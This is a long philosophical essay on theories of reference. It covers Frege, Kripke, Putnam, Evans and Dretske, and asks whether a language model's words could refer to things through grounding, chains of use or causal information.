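# Theories of reference and what it would take for an agent to refer to things in the world

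## What it is to refer, and what a theory of reference must explain

Reference is the relation between a word, thought or other internal state and the thing it picks out. The name "Paris" refers to a city. When someone looks at a tree, their perception is about that tree and not the one behind it. A dot on a map stands for a town, and the spacing of the dots matches the spacing of the towns. Philosophers have studied reference mostly in people and animals, but for several decades they have also asked whether a computer could refer to things.

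According to Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016), sentences, beliefs, perceptions and maps all portray the world as being a certain way, and so each divides the possibilities into those that would make it true and those that would not. "Elvis Presley once visited Paris" is true if Elvis did go there and false otherwise. A name on its own is neither true nor false, but what it refers to affects when a sentence containing it is true. Philosophers call what a representation is about, or what it presents as being so, its *content*, which determines when the representation is correct.

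The *vehicle* is the physical or computational state that carries a content, such as sound waves, ink, or a pattern of firing neurons. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, the philosopher Egan illustrates vehicles and contents with a device that adds. Suppose we assign a number to each of the device's physical states. The device computes addition if going into the state assigned to *n* and then the state assigned to *m* always causes it to go into the state assigned to *n* + *m*. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are their contents. But mappings are easy to come by, as Egan remarks. Anyone can assign numbers to the states of almost anything, so most theorists look for a stronger relation between a state and the thing it represents.

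### Reference and its neighbours

Two expressions can refer to the same thing and still differ in meaning. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but astronomers had to discover this. In *On Sense and Reference*, the German logician Frege called the way an expression presents its object its *sense*. If three lines *a*, *b* and *c* cross at a single point, "the intersection of *a* and *b*" and "the intersection of *b* and *c*" refer to that point in different ways, so a person can learn something from hearing that they are the same. The theories in the coming sections are mainly theories of reference. Those that appeal to biological function, for example, usually leave sense aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.

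Whether a sentence is true depends on both its content and the world. "Paris is the capital of Spain" is false because "Paris" refers to Paris, which is not the capital of Spain. Reference can therefore succeed even in a false sentence.

Reference is also distinct from understanding. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, distinguished between a state meaning something to an organism and the organism being able to know or reflect on that meaning. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest. The purpose is to get rid of competitors, but the chick surely doesn't know that. By the same reasoning, evidence that a machine's states refer would not by itself be evidence that the machine understands anything.

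Consciousness is harder to set aside, because many philosophers hold that reference comes from it. On their view, part of the conscious character of seeing a tree is that the experience presents a tree. Papineau disagrees, holding that states with exactly that conscious character could in principle have represented something else, or nothing. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, leaves consciousness out for a more practical reason. A pedestrian's brain tracks the path and the people on it and adjusts each step, largely without awareness, and this processing seems to use states that are about the surroundings. If it does, a theory can begin with such cases. The dispute remains open, and anyone who thinks reference comes from consciousness will want to know whether a machine is conscious before granting that it refers.

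Words and thoughts probably need separate explanations. The obvious account of words is that "cat" refers to cats because it makes people think about cats. Grice (1957) refined this account in *Meaning*, proposing that a speaker means something by an utterance if, roughly, the speaker intends it to produce an effect in an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. But an intention is already about something, so this account leaves the content of thoughts unexplained. If thoughts got their content from further thoughts that interpreted them, the explanation would never end.

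So most theorists start with thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives three further reasons: thinking creatures seem to have evolved before systems of communication, infants seem to represent things before they can speak, and some thinking animals that do not live socially may lack a system of communication rich enough to give their thoughts content. Not everyone accepts this order. Some work on animal signals explains what an alarm call means without deriving its meaning from content in the caller's brain. The order matters for a machine that produces fluent sentences, since its words might get their reference from human speakers even if nothing inside the machine refers to anything.

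### Meaning that can be false

Smoke means fire, and spots mean measles. Grice called this *natural* meaning. He pointed out that nobody can sensibly say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles," because if he hadn't got measles, the spots didn't mean measles. He contrasted this with three rings on a bus bell, which mean that the bus is full. The rings still mean this if the conductor has made a mistake and the bus has empty seats.

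One object can have both sorts of meaning. In a passage that Dennett quotes, the philosopher Fred Dretske describes a doorbell with a short circuit. The bell rings although nobody is pressing the button, so the ring does not naturally mean that someone is at the door. But the ring can be wrong because it is still supposed to mean that.

To misrepresent the world is to represent it as being some way it is not. Philosophers usually treat the possibility of misrepresentation as the mark of representation, partly for conceptual reasons. A state counts as a belief that today is sunny only if it would be false on a day without sun. A state that could never be wrong would only accompany whatever produced it, as smoke accompanies fire. Dretske argued that only a system with "the power to misrepresent, the capacity to get things wrong," has anything close to meaning when it gets things right.

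Shea's reason has more to do with explanation. People cite errors to explain failures, as when they say that someone missed the train because he thought it was not yet eight o'clock. In a rat, certain cells in the hippocampus (a brain region involved in navigation) fire according to where the animal is. If they misrepresent its position, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and does not reach the food. This is puzzling because whether the firing is correct depends on where the rat really is, and the rat's real location seems to make no difference to how one neuron drives the next.

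The linguist Noam Chomsky disagrees with all of this. According to Egan, he thinks talk of error and of what an internal state is "of" belongs to the informal presentation of theories in cognitive science, not to the theories themselves. On this view, vision scientists can describe how one internal structure gives rise to another without asking what either is about. Egan replies that this counts far too many things as representations, since an intelligent system has all sorts of intermediate states. Her reply seems right, but it shows only that Chomsky should stop using the word "representation".

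### Where content comes from, and who has to read it

The people who installed the doorbell determined what it is supposed to do. The sign "%" means *percent*, and a red octagon means *stop*, because of arrangements among people. Content of this kind is derived. *Underived* content, which many authors call "original" or "intrinsic", does not come from other minds' intentions or interpretations. The regress described above is the main reason to think that some content must be underived.

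Content that needs no interpreter can still be derived. Dennett's vending machine is an example. When someone puts a U.S. quarter in the slot, the machine enters a certain state and accepts the coin without anyone reading that state. But the machine is a quarter-detector, and accepting a metal slug is an error, only because of the shared intention of the people who design, own and use it. Dennett then imagines the machine in Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and material as the U.S. quarter. If the local soft-drink franchise chooses the machine because it accepts balboas, accepting a U.S. quarter becomes an error, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Whatever content the machine's state has is therefore derived from people's intentions.

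Dennett presses the point by imagining someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and hibernates inside a robot that must find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans for four hundred years. No one is awake to interpret the robot's states. Dennett argues that the philosophers Jerry Fodor and John Searle would still have to call the content of those states derived, because a person built the robot for a purpose. Dretske replied that the robot could acquire underived content, but only after it had learned from its own interactions with the world.

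Dennett concluded that human content is derived too, since natural selection built people as survival machines for their genes. Whether that is right depends partly on how "derived" is defined. Natural selection is not a mind, and Dennett himself insists that it involves no representation, so content that comes from it is underived in the sense just given. His more troubling claim does not depend on that definition. He holds that where the evidence supports two readings of what a state is for, there may be no further fact about which is correct.

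Conversely, on Papineau's theory, underived content does need an interpreter of a sort. He holds that a state represents a condition because some other system responds to it with behaviour that suits that condition. He is happy to call this response interpretation, but it consists in acting rather than in having a further thought, so it starts no regress. Finding that a machine's internal states function without anyone reading them would therefore not settle where their content comes from.

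### Two questions for any theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleological theories distinguishes two questions about representation. The representational status question is why a state represents anything at all, when most physical states, such as the temperature of a rock, represent nothing. The content-determination question is why a state that does represent something represents that particular thing. The entry notes that the debate has focused mostly on the second question.

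A photograph shows why the second is difficult. Judy and Trudy are identical twins, and the picture is of Judy. Resemblance cannot make it a picture of Judy, because it resembles Trudy just as well. The natural suggestion is that Judy played the right causal part in producing it, but many things play some causal part. When a dog causes a state in someone's brain, so does the pattern of light on the retina, and the dog is also a brown furry object. A fox in poor light might have caused the same state, so a theory must explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or fox" (the *disjunction problem*). If the state meant whatever caused it, it could never misrepresent anything.

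Shea treats the two questions together because he thinks an account of representation has to answer both. Both are about what gives a state its content, not how an observer could find out what that content is. Most theorists also want an answer that, unlike Grice's appeal to intentions, does not already rely on meaning. An answer that did would assume what they set out to explain.

### Language models and the symbol grounding problem

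A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It works on *tokens*, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. It encodes each token as a *vector*, a long list of numbers. Successive layers of the network transform these vectors, and the numbers they compute are the network's *activations*. The network then gives a probability for every possible next token. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's connections to make the token that actually came next more probable in that context. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that lie close together. After this initial training, developers usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers or on the results of tasks, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests.

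The worry that such a system's words mean something only to its readers predates these systems. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, raised it against the theory that the mind is a *symbol system*. A symbol system is a set of arbitrary physical tokens that explicit rules combine based only on their shape, and that an observer can systematically interpret as being about something. Harnad asked how that interpretation could become "intrinsic to the system, rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads."

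Harnad's example is someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of unknown characters and finds only more of them. The entry for "zebra" gives the characters for "horse" and "stripes", and their entries lead to others. The task is difficult but perhaps possible, since codebreakers manage something like it by drawing on a first language and on experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for a learner with no first language, whose position he considered closer to that of a pure symbol system. In a footnote he added that access to the whole of Chinese literature would not help, which now reads like a judgment against language models. He gave no separate argument for this claim, although a literature contains far more statistical structure than a dictionary.

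Harnad thought the symbol grounding problem arose only for models of the mind, not for AI in general, because an automated dictionary can be useful without intrinsic meaning. He also considered it a strength of neural networks that they avoid the problem, as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that an analogous problem arises for networks trained only on text, whose vectors get their values from how tokens occur with other tokens.

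Defenders of symbol systems answered that symbols get their meaning by being connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought this underestimated the difficulty, since finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. In his proposal, a neural network learns to detect the features that reliably distinguish horses from things we might confuse with them, and the name "horse" attaches to what the network picks out. "Zebra" can then be connected to the world through "horse" and "stripes", so a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one.

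Yet Harnad conceded, with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, that the detector may be wrong. People might have introduced the word "gold" for samples that were all fool's gold, and come to rely on features that real gold lacks. Harnad wrote that "gold" would still have been the right word for what they were trying to pick out all along. If so, something other than the detector must have determined that they were trying to pick out gold rather than fool's gold.

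## How names and kind words refer through chains of use

The fool's gold case suggests that people can refer to something they could not reliably recognise. Names of the long dead raise the same difficulty. Nobody alive has met Cicero, and many people who have heard of him could say only that he was a famous Roman orator, which is true of other men too. Yet they refer to him when they use his name. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that this is possible because of facts outside the speaker's head, such as who first used the word, what they used it for and how it reached the speaker.

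### The description theory

Frege and Bertrand Russell held the older view, that a speaker refers to something by having in mind a description that fits it. If someone associates "Aristotle" with "the teacher of Alexander the Great", the name refers to whoever taught Alexander. This explains how people can talk about someone they have never met, and how "the morning star" and "the evening star" can differ in sense, since each goes with a different description. John Searle and others later replaced the single description with a cluster, so that a name refers to the one individual who fits most of the descriptions, with the more important ones counting for more. If no single individual does, the name refers to nothing.

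In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave at Princeton in January 1970, Kripke drew two consequences from the cluster theory of names. If the theory were true, a speaker would know without any investigation that Aristotle, if he existed, had most of the properties in the cluster, and it would be a necessary truth that he had them. Kripke also required that the descriptions not rely on the reference they are supposed to explain. For example, someone who decides to use "Glunk" for the man he calls "Glunk" has not picked out anybody.

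Kripke began by considering how names work when we talk about what is possible or necessary. Aristotle might never have gone into teaching, and Hitler might have spent his whole life quietly in Linz. When we describe such possibilities, we are still talking about Aristotle and Hitler. A name is therefore a *rigid designator*, meaning that it stands for the same individual whatever possible situation we use it to describe. "The teacher of Alexander" is not rigid, because someone else might have taught him.

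This shows that a name does not mean the same as a description, but Kripke accepted that a description sometimes fixes what a name refers to. If the astronomer Leverrier introduced "Neptune" before anyone had seen the planet, he used it for whichever planet was disturbing the orbits of certain others. He could still have believed that Neptune might have been knocked off course a million years earlier and disturbed nothing.

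In most cases, though, speakers have no suitable description. An ordinary speaker may know only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something", yet still use "Feynman" to refer to him. Other people can say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, but if asked what that theory is, they answer "Einstein's theory". Their description fits only Einstein, but it is circular because they use his name to identify the theory.

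Kripke's best-known case is about a speaker who does have a suitable description. Many people have heard only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man named Schmidt actually did this work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. The description "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" then fits only Schmidt. According to the description theory, anyone who relies on that description is therefore referring to Schmidt when she says "Gödel", and her sentence "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" is trivially true. Kripke holds that she is referring to Gödel and has said something false about him. If he is right, a name can refer to someone who doesn't fit the speaker's description, even when someone else fits it uniquely.

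Kripke also had real examples for critics who might distrust a judgment about such a fanciful case. Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms for the natural numbers, but Kripke had heard that Dedekind found them first. If so, these people have a false belief about Peano, not a true one about Dedekind. Some who conceded this told Kripke that "Gödel" must then be ambiguous, because in "Gödel used a diagonal argument in this step" it seems to refer to whoever wrote the proof. Kripke replied that a speaker who learned of the fraud would withdraw the sentence, which she would have no reason to do if she had meant Schmidt all along.

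Kripke gave two objections to the proposal that the description is "the man to whom most people attribute the proof". First, if most people had learned of the fraud but the speaker had not, she would still be referring to Gödel. Second, if everyone relied on this description, nobody would have attributed the proof to anyone in particular, because each person's attribution would depend on everyone else's.

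P. F. Strawson suggested that one speaker's reference can borrow from another's, as in "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'". Kripke thought this was a good insight but objected to making reference depend on the speaker's memory of where she got the name. Suppose she learned "Cicero" from people talking about the orator, but now thinks she got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Strawson's description picks out the spy, even though she is referring to the orator.

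### Passing a name on

In Kripke's alternative, parents name a baby and talk about him to friends, the friends talk to others, and the name spreads from speaker to speaker. Someone far along this chain of use can refer to him even if she has forgotten where she heard the name and cannot tell him apart from anybody else. Whom she refers to depends on the chain that actually led to her use of the name, whatever she believes about that chain.

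A chain of use begins with a "baptism", in which someone points to a thing or describes it and gives it a name. After that, each person who learns the name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If I hear "Napoleon" and give the name to my pet aardvark, I have started a new use. The sound of the name matters much less than this intention. Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, imagines that his parents' dog Randy becomes famous online as "Candy" because of a typing error. People who then write "Candy" still refer to Randy, as long as their use traces back to when Michaelson's parents named him.

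Kripke said that he was offering a better picture, not a full theory, and he raised some of the difficulties himself. In one of his examples, a teacher tells her class that Newton was the first to think that a force pulls things to the earth, and the children acquire a false belief about Newton. In another, a teacher wants to tell his class that someone squared the circle and uses the first name that occurs to him, "George Smith", which happens to be his neighbour's. It is not clear that these children have a belief about the neighbour, even though a causal chain connects their use of the name to him. So a causal chain is not sufficient for reference, and Kripke did not say exactly what else is needed.

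Keith Donnellan's account of names resembled Kripke's, but some philosophers he influenced now reject the view that a use of a name refers because it traces back to the name's introduction. Devitt (2025) replies to one of them, Jessica Pepp, in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*.

### Water, elms and experts

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam made a similar case about words for kinds of thing, such as "water" and "elm". He challenged two assumptions that philosophers had usually held together. The first is that knowing what a word means consists of being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning determines what it applies to. If both are true, two people in the same psychological state must use the word for the same things.

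Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound from H₂O, whose long formula he shortened to XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew this chemistry. An Earthling, Oscar, and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have had all the same beliefs, feelings and thoughts about what each called "water". But Oscar's word applied to H₂O and his counterpart's to XYZ, so their shared psychological state did not determine what their words applied to.

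One objection is that in 1750 "water" applied to both liquids, and chemists later narrowed its meaning. Putnam answers that when people point at a glass and say "This is water," they mean that something is water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, assuming the glass contains what they and others usually call "water". If the glass turns out to hold gin, they withdraw the definition. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take an indefinite amount of scientific research, so an English speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. This answer depends on the claim that speakers in 1750 already cared about whether liquids were the same in this sense, and not just about taste and use.

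Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. Even so, his word "elm" applied to elms and "beech" to beeches. If the two words were switched on Twin Earth, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Putnam there would mean beech when he said "elm". Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", since he and his duplicate would mean different things by the same word despite being internally identical.

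Putnam and his duplicate differ in the other speakers around them. Many people buy, sell and wear gold rings, but only a few need to be able to test whether a ring is gold, and the rest can rely on them. Putnam called this the *division of linguistic labor*. He compared such words to a steamship, which takes several people to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use. The division of labor cannot explain the case of water in 1750, because no expert on either planet could then have told the two liquids apart. In that case, the difference came from the liquids themselves. Putnam's examples therefore show that reference can depend on the speaker's environment or on other people.

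Most philosophers now accept the general conclusion. The philosopher Sawyer said in the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now" and called Twin Earth a pivotal moment for the discipline.

### The ant and the brain in a vat

Putnam later turned these ideas into a general condition on reference. Suppose an ant crawling across a beach happens to trace a line that looks just like a drawing of Winston Churchill. Few people would say that the ant had represented Churchill. Putnam concluded from this example that a word cannot refer to a thing without the right sort of causal link to it, a condition that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls a causal constraint.

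He applied this to an old sceptical worry. Imagine a brain that has always floated in a vat, where a computer stimulates its nerves so that it seems to live an ordinary life. Could someone wondering about this case actually be such a brain? Putnam argued that she could not:

1. A word refers to a thing only if there is an appropriate causal connection between the word and the thing.
2. The words of a brain that has always been in a vat have no appropriate causal connection to brains or vats.
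3. So such a brain cannot refer to brains or vats.
4. Someone who wonders whether she is a brain in a vat can refer to brains and vats.
5. So she is not such a brain.

Putnam wanted this result for a larger campaign against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is as it is however people think of it. (Another part of that campaign was an argument that one could reshuffle what all our words refer to without changing which sentences are true.)

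The argument depends on which causal connections count as "appropriate". A brain in a vat is causally connected to a brain and a vat, since it is a brain and sits in a vat. Premise 2 is plausible only because these connections seem to be of the wrong kind, and the argument includes no account of the right kind.

Premise 4 is also open to question. A brain in a vat could make the same argument in the same words, and its sentence "I can refer to vats" would also be true, although its word "vats" would refer to something else, perhaps certain states of the computer. So the thinker may be entitled to assert the sentence without knowing which of the two meanings it has. In *Brains in a Vat*, Kirk Ludwig made the related argument that Putnam's account, together with other assumptions Putnam makes, implies that we cannot know what we mean or think, and that fixing this problem undermines Putnam's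 argument for the causal theory.

The ant example gives premise 1 less support than Putnam needed. It shows that resemblance is not enough for reference, but the ant lacked both a causal connection to Churchill and any intention to draw him, so the example does not show that reference requires the causal connection. The word "seventeen" is also a problem for the constraint, because it seems to refer to a number, and numbers do not cause anything. A defender could limit the constraint to concrete things, or allow a word to refer through a description whose own words have the right causal connections, as "Neptune" did at first. In that weaker form the constraint is hard to deny, but it no longer requires every word to have its own causal connection to its referent.

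### How "Madagascar" moved

Kripke's picture makes it hard to see how a name could change its reference by accident. Gareth Evans raised this problem in 1973 with the example of "Madagascar", which once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors and took "Madagascar" for the name of an island, and it now refers to the large island off the coast. Polo meant to follow the sailors' usage, and the people who learned the name from him meant to follow his. An unbroken chain of people who intended to keep the reference therefore leads back to the mainland, so on Kripke's account "Madagascar" should still refer to part of the mainland rather than to the island.

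Evans also imagined a nurse who accidentally switches two babies just after their mothers have named them. Everyone later calls one baby "Jack" because a mother gave that name to the other.

In an addendum to *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke replied that people use names mainly to communicate with one another. They usually do this by intending to use a name as they received it, but so many people now use "Madagascar" for the island that their present intention to refer to it overrides the old link. *Divided Reference in Causal Theories of Names* raises two objections. The first is that the wish to communicate cannot decide between the two intentions, because a general rule in favour of either would make communication easier. The second is that the new intention need not be widespread. If Polo had come home and described in detail a huge island he had visited, calling it "Madagascar", he could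 have been referring to the island from the start.

The historical record is more complicated than Evans's version. *Madagascar revisited* (2014), by John Burgess, places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century. Burgess explains the difference from the Gödel case by distinguishing beliefs and intentions about a particular thing from those about whatever fits some condition. This seems to be the right kind of explanation, because sailors standing on the island were dealing with that island, whereas people who admire "the man who proved incompleteness" have usually had no dealings with Schmidt.

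Michael Devitt's repair is to let a name's reference be fixed more than once. As Michaelson explains it, using a name while perceiving its bearer reinforces the original link. When the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias reached the island around 1500 and (in Michaelson's simplified history) called it "Madagascar", two thoughts lay behind his words. One involved the name he had inherited, which still referred to the mainland, and the other was about the island in front of him. Uses like this count against the old reference, and after enough of them the name refers to the island instead.

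Evans proposed that speakers usually use a name to refer to the dominant source of the information they associate with it. The source is whatever caused the information, even if the information doesn't fit it. As more of what Europeans associated with "Madagascar" came from the island, the island became the dominant source. Evans could still say that "Gödel" refers to Gödel, if Gödel's actions led people to say what they say about him.

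Michaelson objects that both repairs require a voting scheme to decide how heavily to weigh older uses against newer ones. On Devitt's scheme, Dias and his crew would have gone on saying false things about the mainland long after landing. Michaelson proposes that a baptism can be unintentional, and that later events can settle whether one took place. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first scat singing only because others later took up the style. In the same way, Dias's first use of the name counts as a baptism because it led to a settled practice of using the name for the island.

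The drawback is that what a speaker refers to today may depend on what other people do later. Michaelson admits that many will find this counterintuitive, and he leaves open when the older practice ended. The need for weights also seems less damaging than he suggests. A name may have no definite reference while its reference is shifting, and Devitt's full account allows for that. All of the repairs give up the idea that the first naming settles a name's reference for good, because people's later dealings with a thing can matter more.

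Another response, *causal descriptivism*, keeps the description theory by putting the chain into the description. "Gödel" would refer to the man called "Gödel" by the people from whom the speaker got the name, as long as the chain meets whatever conditions the correct theory of reference sets. This gives the right answer about Schmidt. Kripke thought this would save the description theory only trivially. He argued that only someone who had mastered a complex theory of reference would think of such a description, and that the theory would then explain how the name refers, rather than the speaker's knowledge of the description. Defenders can reply that speakers know the theory tacitly, much as they know grammar. But the description fits something only if the chain exists, so the name's reference still depends on the chain.

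### What the first namer names

Suppose the baptism goes smoothly, and someone points to an animal and says "That is a tiger." She is pointing at a particular animal, but also at a male, a mammal, a member of one species, a striped surface and one brief stage in the animal's life. All of these play some part in causing what she sees, so it is hard to say which one she names. Philosophers call this the *qua problem*, after the Latin for "as", because she seems to name the thing *as* a tiger and not *as* a mammal.

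Putnam's account of pointing already contained part of an answer. He held that definitions by pointing come with a *marker*, spoken or understood, such as "liquid" in "This liquid is water" or "animal" in "This animal is a tiger". The marker rules out the glass and the striped surface. It does not settle whether the new word names tigers or mammals, so the namer must also have the right sort of sameness in mind. A more awkward difficulty is that a marker is itself a small description. If "liquid" refers because of an earlier baptism, the same problem arises for that baptism, and at some point a namer must be able to single out a kind of thing without relying on a word.

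If everything the people in Harnad's fool's gold case ever called "gold" was fool's gold, Putnam's condition implies that their word referred to fool's gold. Harnad thought it referred to gold, but he could be right only if something besides the samples linked these people to gold, such as an intention to use the word for a metal that others already knew.

Sometimes people name something that does not exist. Leverrier later explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, which astronomers called "Vulcan". The procedure was the same as for Neptune, but there was no such planet. The chain for "Santa Claus", by contrast, may well lead back to a real saint, but Kripke thought that children who use the name today probably do not refer to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reference, such names at least purport to refer.

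Names without bearers are a serious problem for anyone who holds, as John Stuart Mill did, that a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence. "Vulcan does not exist" is meaningful and true even though "Vulcan" has no bearer. The chain of use does explain why such a word would not refer to something that merely happened to fit its description. Kripke argued that finding animals that looked just like unicorns would not show that the myth was about them, because that would also take a historical connection between the animals and the myth. For the same reason, "Jonah" could refer to a real prophet even if everything in the Bible about him were false.

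### What the chain takes for granted

Kripke acknowledged that his account does not explain reference in other terms, since it takes the intention to use a name with the same reference "as a given". That intention is itself about a word and another person's use of it. The account therefore explains how reference passes between minds that can already have such intentions.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person needs to pick up a name. Martí holds that we need no special cognitive access to things to refer to them. Evans agreed that learning to use a name is easy, but held that thinking about the thing named requires much more. Sainsbury (2025) argues that these views conflict if learning to refer to something by name is enough to let one think about it, and that Evans's position needs major changes. If names do have this power, a student who has only heard of Gödel can think about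 him because she has learned his name. This would partly reverse the usual order of explanation, in which words get their content from thoughts. It would also make it important whether something that picks up names from other people's sentences, as a language model does, must intend to preserve their reference to be a link in the chain.

Borrowing reference from earlier speakers cannot explain how the chain begins. The person who points at a star and says "That is to be Alpha Centauri" must already be seeing the star. Her experience must be of the star and not of the light reaching her eye, and she did not get that connection to the star from another speaker.

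## Information, and the problem of picking out one cause

Perhaps the namer's experience is about the star because the star helps to cause it. On the crude causal theory, a mental state means whatever causes it. The philosopher Dennis Stampe did much to start the modern discussion of causal theories in 1977. He came up with the example of the photograph of Judy, which looks just as much like her twin.

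Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, explained why causation looked more promising than resemblance. Resemblance is symmetrical, but a portrait represents its sitter without the sitter representing the portrait. A thought about a particular tiger is about that tiger alone, and resemblance cannot distinguish it from other tigers that look just like it. Causation can, because if this tiger left the prints on the path, no other tiger did.

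The difficulty, again, is that such a state could never be wrong. Someone who mistook a fox for a dog would be having a true thought about a fox. A better theory must pick out which of a state's possible causes the state is about.

### Dretske's definition of information

Fred Dretske, Stampe's colleague at Wisconsin, looked for a lawful connection between kinds of event instead of a single act of causing. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarised the theory of his 1981 book. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

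P(*s* is *F*, given *r* and *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F*, given *k* alone) < 1.

Here P is a probability and *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given its reading, the probability of petrol is 1. Because of *k*, a message that a chess knight is not on one square carries the information that it is on another if the receiver knows that pieces occupy all the other squares it could have reached.

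The connection must also be lawful. Two rooms may both be at 72°F, but a thermometer in one carries no information about the temperature in the other, because it would show 72°F whatever the temperature there.

Dretske had three reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. First, if the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry the information that something is *F* (at 0.91) and that it is *G* (at 0.91) without carrying the information that it is both. Second, information could be lost in copying. If C makes B 91 per cent likely and B makes A 91 per cent likely, C may make A less than 90 per cent likely, even though each step meets the threshold. Third, he tied information to knowledge, and nobody can know that a ball is red just from knowing that it came from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones.

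Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thought the requirement was a mistake, and it does seem far too strict. Springs weaken and wires corrode, so no real gauge makes anything certain. Dretske answered that talk of information always assumes stable background conditions, which he called *channel conditions*. He set the probability that they fail at zero. He admitted that there is something "arbitrary or pragmatic" about which conditions to treat this way, and argued that the same is true of our concept of knowledge. This is a bigger problem for a theory of content, because if what a state carries information about depends on what someone chooses to hold fixed, its content may depend on an interpreter after all.

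### Dog or fox

Information in Dretske's sense is never false. He said that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. Beliefs can be false, so it is hard to see how information could explain them.

Call some state of a person's brain D, and suppose that we would like to say that D means "dog". D has occurred 100 times. Dogs caused it 95 times, and foxes in poor light caused it 5 times. If we treat these frequencies as probabilities,

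P(dog, given D) = 0.95

P(dog or fox, given D) = 1.

So D carries the information that a dog or a fox is present, but not the information that a dog is present. It also carries the information that an animal is present, but Dretske took a state's content to be the most specific information it carries, and "dog or fox" is more specific than "animal". D therefore means "dog or fox", and the five responses to foxes were not mistakes. If wolves sometimes cause D as well, its content becomes "dog, fox or wolf". This is the disjunction problem, and Fodor's 1984 paper gave it its best-known form.

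Another way of measuring information gives the same value in both directions, whereas reference runs in only one. Suppose that the 100 firings came from 1,000 occasions, with a dog present on 190 of them, a fox on 50, and never both. Given D, a dog is five times as likely as it is overall (0.95 against 0.19), and given a dog, D is five times as likely as it is overall (0.5 against 0.1). The *mutual information* between two events is the logarithm of this ratio, here about 2.3 bits. But although D is supposed to be about dogs, dogs are not about D. Dretske's own definition can hold in one direction without holding in the other. Even so, as Fodor pointed out, one can often learn about a barometer from the weather, though the weather does not represent the barometer.

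Foxes in poor light are only one of the unwanted causes of D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories adds three more. A drug or an electrode might set off D, and so might a question such as "What kind of animal is named Fido?" The image on the retina also causes D whenever someone sees a dog. Philosophers have proposed several ways to exclude these causes, and each works better for some causes than for others.

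### Normal conditions

Stampe proposed that a state represents what would cause it under normal conditions. A tree usually adds one ring a year, so the number of rings represents its age. After a drought the number may be wrong, but it still represents the age.

This deals well with poor light and drugs, which are plausibly abnormal conditions. It deals less well with the question about Fido, because nothing has gone wrong when a question makes someone think of dogs, or when a thought about horses leads to a thought about cows. It also does not exclude the retinal image, which is present even in the best viewing conditions.

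The repair is incomplete even for foxes. Suppose that only dogs cause D in good light. This doesn't explain why D means "dog" rather than "dog in good light", or why it still means "dog" when the light is bad. Fodor raised the second problem using one of Stampe's own examples, in which wood-boring insects leave marks like tree rings. Under normal conditions, the rings would have represented the tree's age. It does not follow that the rings made by the insects misrepresent its age, since they might represent the insects' work instead.

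Fodor also doubted that anyone could say which conditions are normal without bringing in a purpose. The width of a coin in his pocket varies slightly with the temperatures of the air and his body. If we hold either temperature fixed, the coin's width tracks the other, and nothing makes one of them the thing represented and the other a background condition. With a thermometer we know which is which, because people make thermometers to measure the air.

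At the time, Fodor was willing to rely on purposes found in nature, though he later turned against the idea. He noticed that if a belief means what would cause it when the mind is working properly, then any belief formed when everything is working properly must be true. This is odd, because most people would think that a careful person with good eyesight can still form a false belief through bad luck.

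### The learning period

Dretske's own solution was to separate the period when a person learns a concept from the time afterwards. When a child learns what a bird is, adults show her birds and other things and correct her answers, until some state in her head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. From then on, that state means "bird". If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she has misrepresented it.

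He used the same approach to explain why a child who learns about water doesn't acquire a concept of oxygen. Every sample of water she sees also contains oxygen, so the signals that reach her carry information about both. Which concept she acquires depends on which of the two she is responding to, and we can test this by showing her rust or air. If she doesn't call them water, she wasn't responding to oxygen.

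Fodor called the proposal "ingenious but hopeless". A person doesn't stop learning a concept at a particular moment and only then begin to use it in earnest. Also, if only learned states can be false, then innate states cannot be false.

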